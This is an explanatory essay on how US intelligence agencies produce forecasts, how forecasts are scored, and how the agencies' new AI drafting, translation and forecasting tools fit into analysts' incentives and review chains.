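# Organizational incentives inside intelligence agencies and the use of AI analytic tools

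## How does a question become an intelligence forecast?

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign governments, armed groups and other threats. Their analysts work out what it means, and the agencies pass the result to the officials who make national security decisions. The agencies are now giving analysts artificial intelligence tools that search, translate, draft and forecast. Whether such a tool changes a decision depends partly on how good it is. It also depends on who in the organization may change a draft, who gets credit when the draft reaches the White House, and who takes the blame when the forecast is wrong.

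Most of those arrangements are older than the tools, and following one question through the system will show them. Suppose a senior official on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, wants to know whether country X's government will fall within six months. The country is invented, but the steps are those of the United States, which has published far more about its procedures than most countries have.

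### Who does analysis, and why so many of them

The United States has 18 intelligence agencies. *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Fingar, 2011) described a system of 16, with 19 separate analytic units and roughly 100,000 employees, about a fifth of them analysts. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) belongs to no department and is the main source of analysis for the National Security Council staff. The Defense Intelligence Agency works chiefly for the military, the Bureau of Intelligence and Research for the State Department, and the Marine Corps Intelligence Activity for the Marines. Other analysts specialize in one kind of material, such as intercepted signals or satellite photographs. Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, to oversee the whole system. Its director coordinates the agencies but does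 not run them.

According to Fingar, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council (the ODNI body that assembles joint assessments), the main reason for having so many analytic offices is that officials trust "their" analysts, whom they know and who understand their work, more than strangers in a central office. He had in mind a chain of small neighborhood shops, with better links between them, instead of one distant megastore. Having many offices also guards against shared error. The Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that the Director of National Intelligence has a legal duty to ensure "competitive analysis," so that more than one group looks at the hard questions. Fingar, who helped design this arrangement, concedes that it also preserved needless duplication and bureaucratic rivalry.

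### The question and the desk it reaches

The official's question enters the system through tasking, the process that turns policymakers' questions and priorities into work for collectors and analysts. A policymaker is any civilian or military official who receives intelligence and uses it to make decisions. Direct questions make up a large share of the work at the top. Treverton writes in *Why the director of national intelligence needs more than political loyalty* that the National Intelligence Council produced some 700 analyses in his last year as chair, and about 400 of them answered questions from the national security adviser or a deputy.

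Only the person asking, or the staff who relay the request, can change the text at this point, and the wording matters a great deal. For example, a forecast of whether X's government will "fall" depends on whether the word covers a prime minister's resignation that leaves the same party in power. Fingar recalls a request from a senior director's staff for an update on political reconciliation, reconstruction and public safety in Iraq. The request seemed to call for the usual charts, and the Council would have answered the wrong question if Fingar had not checked. The director wanted evidence on whether progress toward elections was helping with reconstruction and public safety, which it was not.

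Policymakers seldom face consequences for asking bad questions, according to Rob Johnston, an anthropologist who founded the CIA's program for learning from its own operations and analysis. "It's always an intelligence failure and a policy success," he says in the Statecraft interview *How to Be a Good Intelligence Analyst*. Johnston spent much of his career on the intelligence side, and policymakers would no doubt describe it differently.

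How much attention a topic gets before anyone asks about it depends on a standing list, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, describes the framework in *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* as perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing the whole intelligence enterprise. Its rules are in a 2021 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. The president and the national security adviser set the top tier. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads propose the rest, and a senior expert on each topic reconciles their proposals. Only the Director of National Intelligence can then change a priority. Agencies tag their collection requirements and programs of analysis with the framework's codes, and ODNI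 uses these records to judge how well the agencies have responded and to inform budgets. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022) required senior officials to meet at least every two years to update the president's own list.

Few analysts follow a country low on the list. Johnston estimates that perhaps a dozen analysts across all the agencies were following Tunisia when a protester there set himself on fire, the event that set off the Arab Spring. For a time, the CIA devoted only half of one full-time post to the country. After a surprise like the Arab Spring, managers rush in people from elsewhere, who have to learn about the country while policymakers are already asking about it.

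If the agency already covers X, an analyst holds the account, which is the country or subject that analyst is responsible for. Small agencies tend to give even new analysts broad accounts, while large ones start them on narrow accounts, which Fingar observes builds depth but limits breadth. So the question may go to someone who knows X's army very well but almost nothing about its public finances. That analyst will also have read the agency's earlier work on X. Johnston calls the view built up in such work the analytic line, and anyone who departs from it has to justify doing so.

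### From raw reports to a draft

The analyst works from raw reports, such as an intercepted call, a cable from an officer who runs a spy inside X's interior ministry, satellite images of barracks, and local newspapers. A raw report is one source's information before anyone has weighed it against the rest. Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who briefed a vice president, points out in *What They Want to Hear* that such reports come with descriptions of the source and caveats about its reliability, so that readers know how far to trust each one. The next stage is finished intelligence, a reviewed written assessment that goes to policymakers.

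The collector controls the wording of the raw report, and the analyst cannot change it but decides whether to rely on it. Even a perfect intercept can mislead, because the people talking may be lying to each other. Johnston cites the recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, in which his generals lied to him. If a source turns out to be bad, both the collecting agency and the analyst who relied on it bear some responsibility.

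Then the analyst writes the forecast, the only stage at which it is a single person's judgment. The analyst follows the tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). A research note from the National Intelligence University traces these standards to two failures: September 11 and the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which contained unexplained statements of confidence. Congress required regular evaluation of tradecraft in 2004. The first version of the directive followed in 2007, and ODNI has revised it since.

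Under Directive 203 analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine tradecraft standards. Analysts have to:

1. describe the quality of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain uncertainty;
3. separate information from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyze alternatives;
5. show why the matter is relevant to the reader;
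6. argue clearly;
7. explain how a judgment changes or continues earlier ones;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual material where it helps.

For the draft on country X, the second and eighth standards matter most. Under the eighth, analysts should be accurate, but they should also not avoid difficult judgments to lower the risk of being wrong, and they should state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough for someone to check it later. "The prime minister will probably lose office by June" is clear enough to check, unlike "The government faces mounting pressure."

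The second standard comes with a fixed vocabulary. To express a probability, the analyst must pick words from one of two sets:

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
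| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops short of 0 and 100, so an analyst using it cannot claim certainty. A product that mixes words from the two sets must include a disclaimer. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, not how likely the event is. For example, an analyst may think a country's government will likely fall but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one source. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

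The "roughly even chance" band spans ten percentage points, and the "likely" band spans twenty-five. An analyst who privately puts the chance at 70% will write "likely" in the draft, and so will a colleague who puts it at 56%.

### Managers, then everyone else

The draft goes to a manager, who can change anything in it or send it back. Johnston describes the work as a loop of reading, thinking, writing and being told to write it again. The loop is longer for the most prestigious products. In The Cipher Brief's *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief*, a contributor asks readers whether they have ever been through more than five rounds of edits, and tells them to expect that the analysis that reaches the president will be the intelligence community's and no longer their own.

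The author gives up ownership of the words, yet getting an item into the President's Daily Brief is one of the things the system rewards, according to the interviewer in the Statecraft conversation, who was relaying a diagnosis by Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm. Directive 203 makes the head of each agency responsible for ensuring that its products apply the standards properly. ODNI also evaluates finished products against those standards. It says that it evaluates hundreds of them a year, surveys thousands of analysts and managers, and reports to Congress. Directive 203 does not require anyone to keep a running record of which forecasts came true.

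Next comes coordination, in which other offices and agencies with a stake in the subject clear the draft. For a question put to all the agencies, the National Intelligence Council's officer for X's region calls in colleagues from each agency concerned. "They will argue about the answer," Treverton writes, and then agree on one. A simple question can take a few hours and a major National Intelligence Estimate several months. If the CIA's analyst wants "likely" and the State Department's wants "roughly even chance," because diplomats in X's capital think the army will back the prime minister, the officer can look for wording both will accept or print both views. Fingar insists that an estimate should aim for clarity, not consensus, and that well-argued disagreements belong in the summary up front. He adds that this was not always so before the Council moved to ODNI.

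Every participant can now alter the text, or at least attach a dissent, so the author no longer controls it alone. Blame is shared too, since an error in a coordinated assessment belongs to everyone who cleared it. But one person can still face the consequences. In 2025 the Council contradicted the White House by concluding that the Venezuelan leader had not directed a Venezuelan gang to enter the United States. By Curlee's account, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, pressed the Council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding, and when he refused, Gabbard had him escorted out of the building. The administration says it is ending the politicization of intelligence. Curlee lost a White House post under this administration and writes as an opponent.

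Coordination has since weakened. In *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, Banco and Landay (2026) reported in November that the CIA has stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council. Their sources said that output has slowed and that none of the Council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. A CIA spokesperson told them that the agency "participates fully" in the Council's process, and an ODNI official said production was close to its historical trend. Two former officials and a current one said that some analysts now avoid writing anything at odds with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. If they are right, an analyst who expects X's government to fall may soften that forecast before any manager sees it, if X's leader is a friend of the president.

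### The President's Daily Brief

Most finished intelligence goes to the desk officers, commanders and assistant secretaries who deal with the subject. A few items go into the President's Daily Brief, a short set of assessments built around the president's agenda. It began in 1961 as a checklist for John F. Kennedy and took its present name in 1964 under Lyndon Johnson, according to The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*. ODNI leads it, though Treverton writes that the CIA still produces most of the items. Only a small share of analysts write for it more than a few times a year. Briefers take it to senior officials around Washington, and the analyst who wrote an item sometimes presents it in the Oval Office.

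The briefer can choose what to stress. The policymaker can ask for more, set the item aside, or repeat it in a meeting without the caveats, so that "likely, with low confidence" becomes "the CIA says he's finished." No reviewer checks the policymaker's version, but if X's government survives, people will remember the forecast as the CIA's.

### Scoring the answer

Six months later, the government of X has either fallen or it has not, and it is possible to say how good the forecast was. The usual measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the government falls and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it survives. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Over many questions, the forecaster's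 score is the average. (Some studies add the squared gaps for "it happens" and "it does not happen" together, which doubles every figure.)

Because the score squares the error, a forecaster who cares only about the score does best to be honest. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where lower is better. The first term is the irreducible uncertainty of the event, and the second is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while saying 90% to sound decisive or retreating to 50% gives 0.25.

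A single result proves little, because events forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten. A score also means little without a comparison. If governments like X's fall in 5% of six-month periods, someone who knows only that rate and always forecasts 5% will average about 0.05, which looks excellent. Forecasts made in words are hard to score because the analyst can decide afterward what the words meant. If the government survives, a forecast that its fall was "likely" scores 0.30 if "likely" meant 55%, and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

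### Trusted, ignored, laundered

A score cannot measure whether anyone used the forecast. Three terms describe what can happen to a forecast, whether its probability came from a person or a machine.

People trust a forecast or finding when they give it weight in a judgment or decision, whether or not it deserves that weight. Fingar describes a case from human analysis in which American officials changed their approach to illicit Chinese sales of chemical weapon ingredients once they understood that Beijing had limited ability to enforce its own export rules.

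A forecast is ignored when it is available but gets no weight. In 1970 the defense analyst Andrew Marshall reported to Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, a "widely shared suspicion" that the president never read the CIA's daily brief. FAS's *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)* describes the memo.

A forecast is laundered when someone hides its origin, presenting either machine output as human judgment or a human preference as a machine's finding. Curlee describes something close to the second case, in Baghdad in March 2005. An hour before a call with the president, a general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks. She printed what was left. It was still nominally the analyst's work, but the general had chosen what to leave out. The software was an ordinary office program, so the episode is evidence about people and rank,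 not about AI.

All three can happen to one product. Imagine that the analyst on X asks an AI system for a probability, gets 70%, finds it persuasive and writes "we judge it likely" without mentioning the system. The analyst has trusted the system and passed off its output as human judgment, and managers and other agencies clear it on that basis. The forecast then goes to the official who asked the question, who has already decided to back X's government and ignores it.

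## What can the agencies' AI tools do, and who signs the result?

In public remarks in 2026, intelligence officials have described giving analysts AI tools that sort reports, translate, and write and check drafts. They have not described one that estimates probabilities, which is what the analyst on country X asked for. The public evidence about which tools the agencies have comes from officials' statements in speeches and press reports, often from events for technology companies. The evidence about how well AI forecasts comes separately, from public tournaments whose questions no intelligence agency chose.

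### Finding and translating reports

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and other signals, collects far more than its staff can read. "Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that he expects analysts to use AI soon to evaluate scattered pieces of information, work that can now take days or weeks.

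Translation is further along. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes an NSA program that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can read only the relevant fraction of millions of intercepted messages. It also describes OSIRIS, a CIA system that summarizes public material such as news and answers analysts' questions about it through a chatbot.

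For country X, these tools help determine which raw reports the analyst sees. Sorting errors are harder to notice than translation errors, because the analyst never sees a report that the tool ranked too low, whereas someone can catch a bad translation by going back to the recording.

ExecutiveGov quotes Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, as saying that the technology "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" compliance with the law. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reports that NSA staff give final approval on whether AI systems comply with laws and regulations. That check concerns legality, and a lawful translation can still be inaccurate, for example by turning "we may move on Friday" into "we will move on Friday."

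### Products that go out almost untouched

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, may have gone furthest in taking people out of the process. Its best-known AI effort, Project Maven, uses software to recognize objects in pictures and video. Discussing this work, The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products now reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement."

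The article does not identify the products or explain what "minimal" means, and both matter. If the product is a count of armored vehicles outside X's presidential palace, an error is fairly easy to find, because someone can recount the vehicles in the picture. If it is a paragraph on what the vehicles are for, the tool has produced a judgment that an analyst, a manager and several other agencies would normally have argued over.

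### The CIA's AI coworkers

The fullest public account of AI in written analysis comes from Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, in an April 9, 2026 talk at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security nonprofit. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that he said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. A Politico story reposted by Simple News Channel, *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), describes the CIA as testing 300 projects, including some for translation and processing large datasets. Neither figure measures how many analysts use the results on an ordinary day.

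Ellis also said that within a couple of years every CIA analytic platform would have "AI coworkers," which he described as a classified version of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. These tools would draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, compare drafts with the tradecraft standards and flag trends for analysts to investigate. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

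"It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said of the AI coworker. That is plausible when the tool edits, but less so when it drafts key judgments, because those contain the forecast. If the coworker reads the file on X and proposes "We judge that X's government will likely fall by June," it has chosen a word that means a 55–80% probability. An analyst who would have written "roughly even chance" then has to overrule a finished sentence and perhaps explain why. A drafting tool can therefore put an AI forecast into an assessment even though nobody asked for one.

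Checking drafts against the standards looks less risky, at least for the mechanical rules. Software can spot a sentence that combines a confidence level with a likelihood, or a draft that mixes the two official sets of probability words. It can also flag missing alternatives. But no one can check the judgment's accuracy until June.

### The first AI-generated report

In the same speech, Ellis said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Government Executive reported only that the agency had used AI to generate it, while Politico called it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report." Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further in its headline, but the article ends by describing the report as possibly the first written with no human involvement.

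"Autonomous" could mean that a person chose the subject, the machine gathered material and wrote the text, and an officer read and released it. It could also mean that nobody read the text before its release. The press accounts of the speech do not make clear which happened, and they omit the report's subject, its readers and the model that wrote it.

They also leave open what kind of report it was. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog account by someone who heard the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs spies. The post is thin evidence because it is enthusiastic and loosely worded. But if it is right, the report may have been a raw report rather than finished intelligence. A raw report puts an officer's notes from a source into a standard format, which is a much smaller step than deciding what the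 notes mean.

### Risk, and the person responsible

Ellis's superior, CIA Director John Ratcliffe, was blunter about speed. In the CIA's text of his June 30, 2026 speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he argues that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free way to adopt new technology, because there isn't one. He said it will take "smart risks," experiment and correct its course as it goes. He also complained of a culture that had too often put process ahead of speed, and described a drive to buy technology in months instead of years.

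Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow," much as Ellis had promised that human beings would make the "key decisions." Neither statement specifies who decides. It could be the analyst who accepts a drafted sentence, the manager who clears it, or the president, who would have made the decision anyway. Insurance Journal (2026) noted in its account of Ratcliffe's speech that guidelines on the use of AI tools did not directly address how much human involvement is required. It also reported that the Pentagon's revised principles for selecting battle targets allow AI to initiate an action while people monitor it, whereas people had previously taken the first step.

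The head of each agency is still responsible for the tradecraft standards of written analysis, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the first draft. In practice, responsibility depends on what the people lower down do with the draft, and the rules for that are still unsettled. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said that analysts are already trying out ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. The publication lists how much confidence to attach to an AI finding as one of several open questions.

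### How well AI forecasts

Most trustworthy tests of AI forecasting are live, meaning the system must answer before anyone knows the outcome. Tests on past questions are easier to run, but the answers can leak, because a model may have read about the event in training or a search engine may return an article from after the deadline. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of 11 analyses, discusses a system with a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for human experts (lower is better). Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Their live test had only 64 questions, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market consensus.

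The best-known live test is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. The paper that introduced it, *ForecastBench* (2024), describes a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions. Software creates some by filling in templates from running records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute compares AI models with superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate over many questions, and adjusts the scores for difficulty because the humans and the newest models answered different questions.

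In 2024 expert human forecasters clearly beat the best AI model, but the gap then narrowed fairly steadily. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for one tested a year later. Superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead of the best systems. The institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In spring 2026 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the scores on market questions at about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. The square roots of these scores give typical misses of about 20 and 24 percentage points.

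By July, the Forecasting Research Institute was reporting that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI matched them on the record-based questions in May, and that a system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, discards what is stale or irrelevant, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model study their reasoning before it gives a final forecast. In the overall comparison with superforecasters, Cassi's *p*-value was 0.41, which means roughly that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in five. The best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind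 were at about 0.15.

One serious objection to this result, raised in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, is that the superforecasters last gave forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that has not been updated since. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

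The other objection concerns market questions, where entrants receive the current market price along with the question and could do well by submitting that price as their forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of August 11. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecaster median, so the objection applies equally to human forecasters and AI systems.

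A tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of a frozen opponent. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered questions on politics, economics, technology and other subjects from January to April 2026, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on other questions, and separately combined those of the professionals.

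Metaculus compared the bots with the humans using a logarithmic score, not the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question that comes out yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the bots' probability and *h* is the humans'. If the humans gave 70% and the bots 60%, the bots get about −15. A score of zero means the bots and humans did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
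| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. At −1.25 the shortfall is about 1%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to have larger margins on the questions they won. The bots were slightly behind (−2.51) on yes-or-no questions, the kind the official asked about X, and ahead on questions that asked for a number, though both samples are small.

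The best AI systems now forecast public questions about as well as a panel of very good humans. Some of their strength came from combining bots, since nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but adding bots past about ten made the team worse. The leading bots were also purpose-built. Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own, each giving a standard prompt to a different commercial model, and for the first time none of them reached the top ten. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that AI has arrived at the top level, but it also puts off-the-shelf models well short of the professionals as of May 2026. Although newer models have come out since, an analyst who types a question into a general-purpose chatbot on a classified network is not using the system that tied with the professionals.

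### From public questions to classified ones

The test results might not apply to Country X at all. The bots worked from news searches, while the analyst has an intercepted call, a cable about a source in the interior ministry, and pictures of the barracks. A bot with access to all of that might do better than it does on public questions, or it might accept a general's lies in the call as true. Neither tournament tested this, because neither included secret reports with their caveats about sources. To find out, an agency would have to run its own live test on its own questions and score the answers.

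Most questions an analyst faces also lack a market price. On ForecastBench, the price is such a strong hint that hardly anyone improves on it. Nobody trades on an obscure ministry reshuffle, so a system that owes much of its score to staying near the price would have no price to follow.

Rare events are a harder problem because of how forecasts are scored. Imagine 1,000 questions about coups, of which ten happen. One forecaster says 1% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.0099. Another says 50% on twenty questions, including all ten real coups, and 0% on the rest, and gets a better score of 0.005. The second forecaster is much more useful to a policymaker, who now has twenty possible coups to consider instead of a thousand. But the scores differ by only about 0.005, less than a third of the gap between superforecasters and the best AI in early 2026. In a tournament of 99 questions, about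 one coup would happen, and chance would outweigh that difference.

Average scores reward forecasters for predicting that little will change. In its prompt, Metaculus tells its own bots to remember that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This advice suits a tournament in which two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions came out no. An office that warns of surprises may need to give the status quo less weight, and would then have to accept more false alarms.

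Every tournament question comes with a deadline and precise rules for deciding the answer. Cassi's system can split a question into parts, but someone has to ask it first. Almost no one in Washington was asking whether a protest in a Tunisian town would bring down governments across the region. AI that watches incoming reports might help by flagging an odd pattern before an analyst thinks to look for it, which is roughly what Ellis's coworkers are supposed to do with trends. The forecasting tests do not measure how well AI does this.

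An agency's forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, which a Metaculus bot's forecast rarely does. If the CIA warns that X's army is about to stage a coup, and Washington quietly tells the generals that it knows, the coup may not happen. The forecast then gets a bad score because Washington acted on it.

### How fast should the agencies change?

In September 2026, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published *Software-Defined Intelligence* by Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the agency. He argues that advances in generative AI are increasing the pressure for radical change in how the agencies meet their customers' demands. The title refers to a new way of thinking about all intelligence work, not only analysis. Schlickenmaier divides this approach into six forms and proposes investments and policy changes to bring it about. Without change, he warns, the intelligence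 community could find itself "obsolete before it knows it."

The worry predates the current models. Schlickenmaier's *Agile Analysis* (2023) noted that commercial satellite companies had led public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, and that private firms could now collect signals from space. The agencies were losing their monopoly on collection. If AI also weakens their monopoly on analysis, the official who wants to know about X could get odds from a commercial forecasting system within minutes, while the draft is still in its third round of edits. Those odds would not draw on the secret reports, but the official would have them before the meeting.

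Ratcliffe, like Schlickenmaier, thinks the CIA has been slow and wants it to move faster, but the official statements are more cautious about what has to change. Ellis describes AI as a coworker inside the platforms that analysts already use, which leaves the chain of managers and coordination as it was. The Cipher Brief observes that an analyst may now get a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to clear them. Faster drafting does little about that delay and may even lengthen the queue. Schlickenmaier's case for reworking the process therefore seems stronger, though obsolescence is only his prediction.

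The case for going slower rests partly on what the technology can do. In *Emergent Intelligence* (December 2025), Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, two CIA strategists and a retired colleague, wrote that their ideas rely heavily on substantial further advances in AI. Some of those advances have presumably been made since, given how much forecasting scores improved within a year.

The other argument for caution is about responsibility, and it holds even if the tools score better. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation in which policymakers have a service observe and interpret events for them because they cannot be in the room when a foreign government deliberates. If the analyst then delegates to a machine, the policymaker is relying on something she did not choose and may not know about.

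Some people who want to replace the old process entirely still want humans to make the judgments. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners building intelligence programs for commercial clients, finds Schlickenmaier's earlier proposals too modest. It proposes replacing the single finished report with a continuous record of judgments, each saved as the analyst made it and later given a Brier score. But it leaves those judgments to humans, arguing that a model's account of its reasoning, however fluent, is not a reliable record of why it reached its conclusion.

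That also causes trouble under an existing rule, Directive 203, which requires analysts to explain their uncertainty, not just state it. An analyst who adopts a machine's 70% estimate on country X can copy the reasons it generated but cannot vouch that those reasons produced the estimate.

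## What have people who watched analysts at work found?

Human analysts often cannot explain their estimates. In the Statecraft interview, Johnston recalls that the CIA's best performers found it very hard to describe how they did their analysis. Researchers have to watch analysts at work to learn how they form judgments, but few can enter the buildings where they work. Two researchers have published accounts from the inside. Johnston studied analysts across the agencies after September 11, and Bridget Nolan, a sociologist, studied the National Counterterrorism Center while working there as a CIA analyst. Both did their fieldwork before generative AI existed, so they describe the workplace that AI tools are entering, not the tools' effects.

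### Two insiders and their methods

Johnston had a two-year fellowship at the CIA's in-house research center and began work four days after the September 11 attacks. His book, *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2005), draws on 489 interviews, as well as focus groups and time spent watching analysts and sometimes joining in their tasks. Fourteen organizations gave him access, from the CIA and the NSA to the Treasury Department. He spoke to managers and readers of intelligence as well as analysts. His assignment was to find out what makes analysis worse, so the book focuses on problems.

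Johnston acknowledges other weaknesses. He had no earlier study to compare his results with. His interviewees were angry about the attacks, which may have made them more candid or more biased. He also came to sympathize with the analysts, and he tried to correct for this by checking each interview finding against what he had observed. He usually reports the views of "a majority" without giving a figure, so a reader cannot tell whether he means 55% or 95%.

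Nolan's study is narrower, and she did it from inside the center, which the government created after September 11 to bring together officers from different agencies in the hope that they would share information. Her fieldwork ran from January 2010 to January 2011, while she was also working full time as a counterterrorism analyst (Kelley, *CIA Analyst Details The Fundamental Paradox Of The 'War On Terror'*). She interviewed 20 colleagues between August and December 2010 (Nolan 2018, *Ethnographic Research in the U.S. Intelligence Community*). On average, they were about 32 and had spent two and a half years at the center. Thirteen gave the CIA as their home agency. She already knew most of them, and a few others volunteered after hearing about the study.

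Nolan's sample of 20 mostly young people, most of them acquaintances, cannot show how common an experience is across the agencies. She thinks they resembled analysts in general, except perhaps in the share of women (13 of 20), but she had no official figures to check this against. Her colleagues also treated her as a CIA person, and the CIA ranked above the other agencies, so she used her own experiences only when colleagues confirmed them.

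Both researchers relied on written notes instead of recordings. Nolan took notes by hand because the CIA and the center ban recording devices, and could get an exact quotation only if the speaker waited or repeated it. Johnston used notes partly because of the secrecy of the work. Some quotations in both studies may therefore be approximate.

Publishing was difficult too. People who have held a CIA clearance must submit anything they write about the job to the agency's Publications Review Board before showing it to an editor or an academic adviser. A Federation of American Scientists article on Nolan's dissertation says the CIA tried to block it even though it contained no classified information, partly on the grounds that it "may not be understood by the public." Nolan resigned so that she could publish. She explains that the board can reject only classified material from former employees,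 but can also reject current employees' work for other reasons, such as interference with their duties.

The board's decisions can be erratic. By January 2015 it had cleared a passage in which Nolan wrote that her polygraph test lasted eight hours. On November 14, 2017, it removed the word "eight," and two days later it put the word back.

The review does not seem to have removed the criticism, since both works are unflattering to the agencies. In the foreword to Johnston's book, Treverton warns that many people in intelligence will not like its conclusions. The works probably lost more detail than criticism. Nolan left out some scenes because they were too sensitive and others to protect her colleagues. Readers can learn how analysts treat one another, but seldom which assessment was worse because of it or what a policymaker did as a result.

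### Writing instead of analyzing

Most of the analysts Johnston interviewed named time as one of their greatest constraints. One spent the day reading incoming reports, writing, answering email and clearing other people's papers, and did the "real analysis" at home. Another used to have 60% of the working week for longer studies and now had 20 to 25%. One said that "people seem to have confused writing with analyzing," and several compared the job to working for a news channel with access to secrets.

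A minority disagreed. Some worked in offices whose whole job was current reporting, and one on a quiet account still had at least 60% of the week for self-chosen work. The managers were divided about what policymakers wanted. One said that policymakers never complained about the daily items and probably had no time for anything longer. Another said that theirs liked longer pieces and did not want to be "spoon fed." So the pressure for short items came partly from what managers believed policymakers wanted.

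Employees also believed that promotion depended on how many daily items they produced and whether senior policymakers noticed them. One analyst expected someone who wrote a single paragraph and two bullet points for a daily brief to get the recognition over someone who wrote a 12-page study. Another described a $5,000 "team award" that went to the one person who had published the most. Johnston recorded what employees believed, and one interviewee conceded that rewarding volume was not official policy. But analysts who believe that volume is rewarded have a reason to write short items, whether or not they are right.

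The analysts also explained why they could not judge one another by quality. "Quality? How do you measure quality?" one asked, adding that you could count quantity. The Brier score is a partial measure of quality for forecasts, if someone keeps the records.

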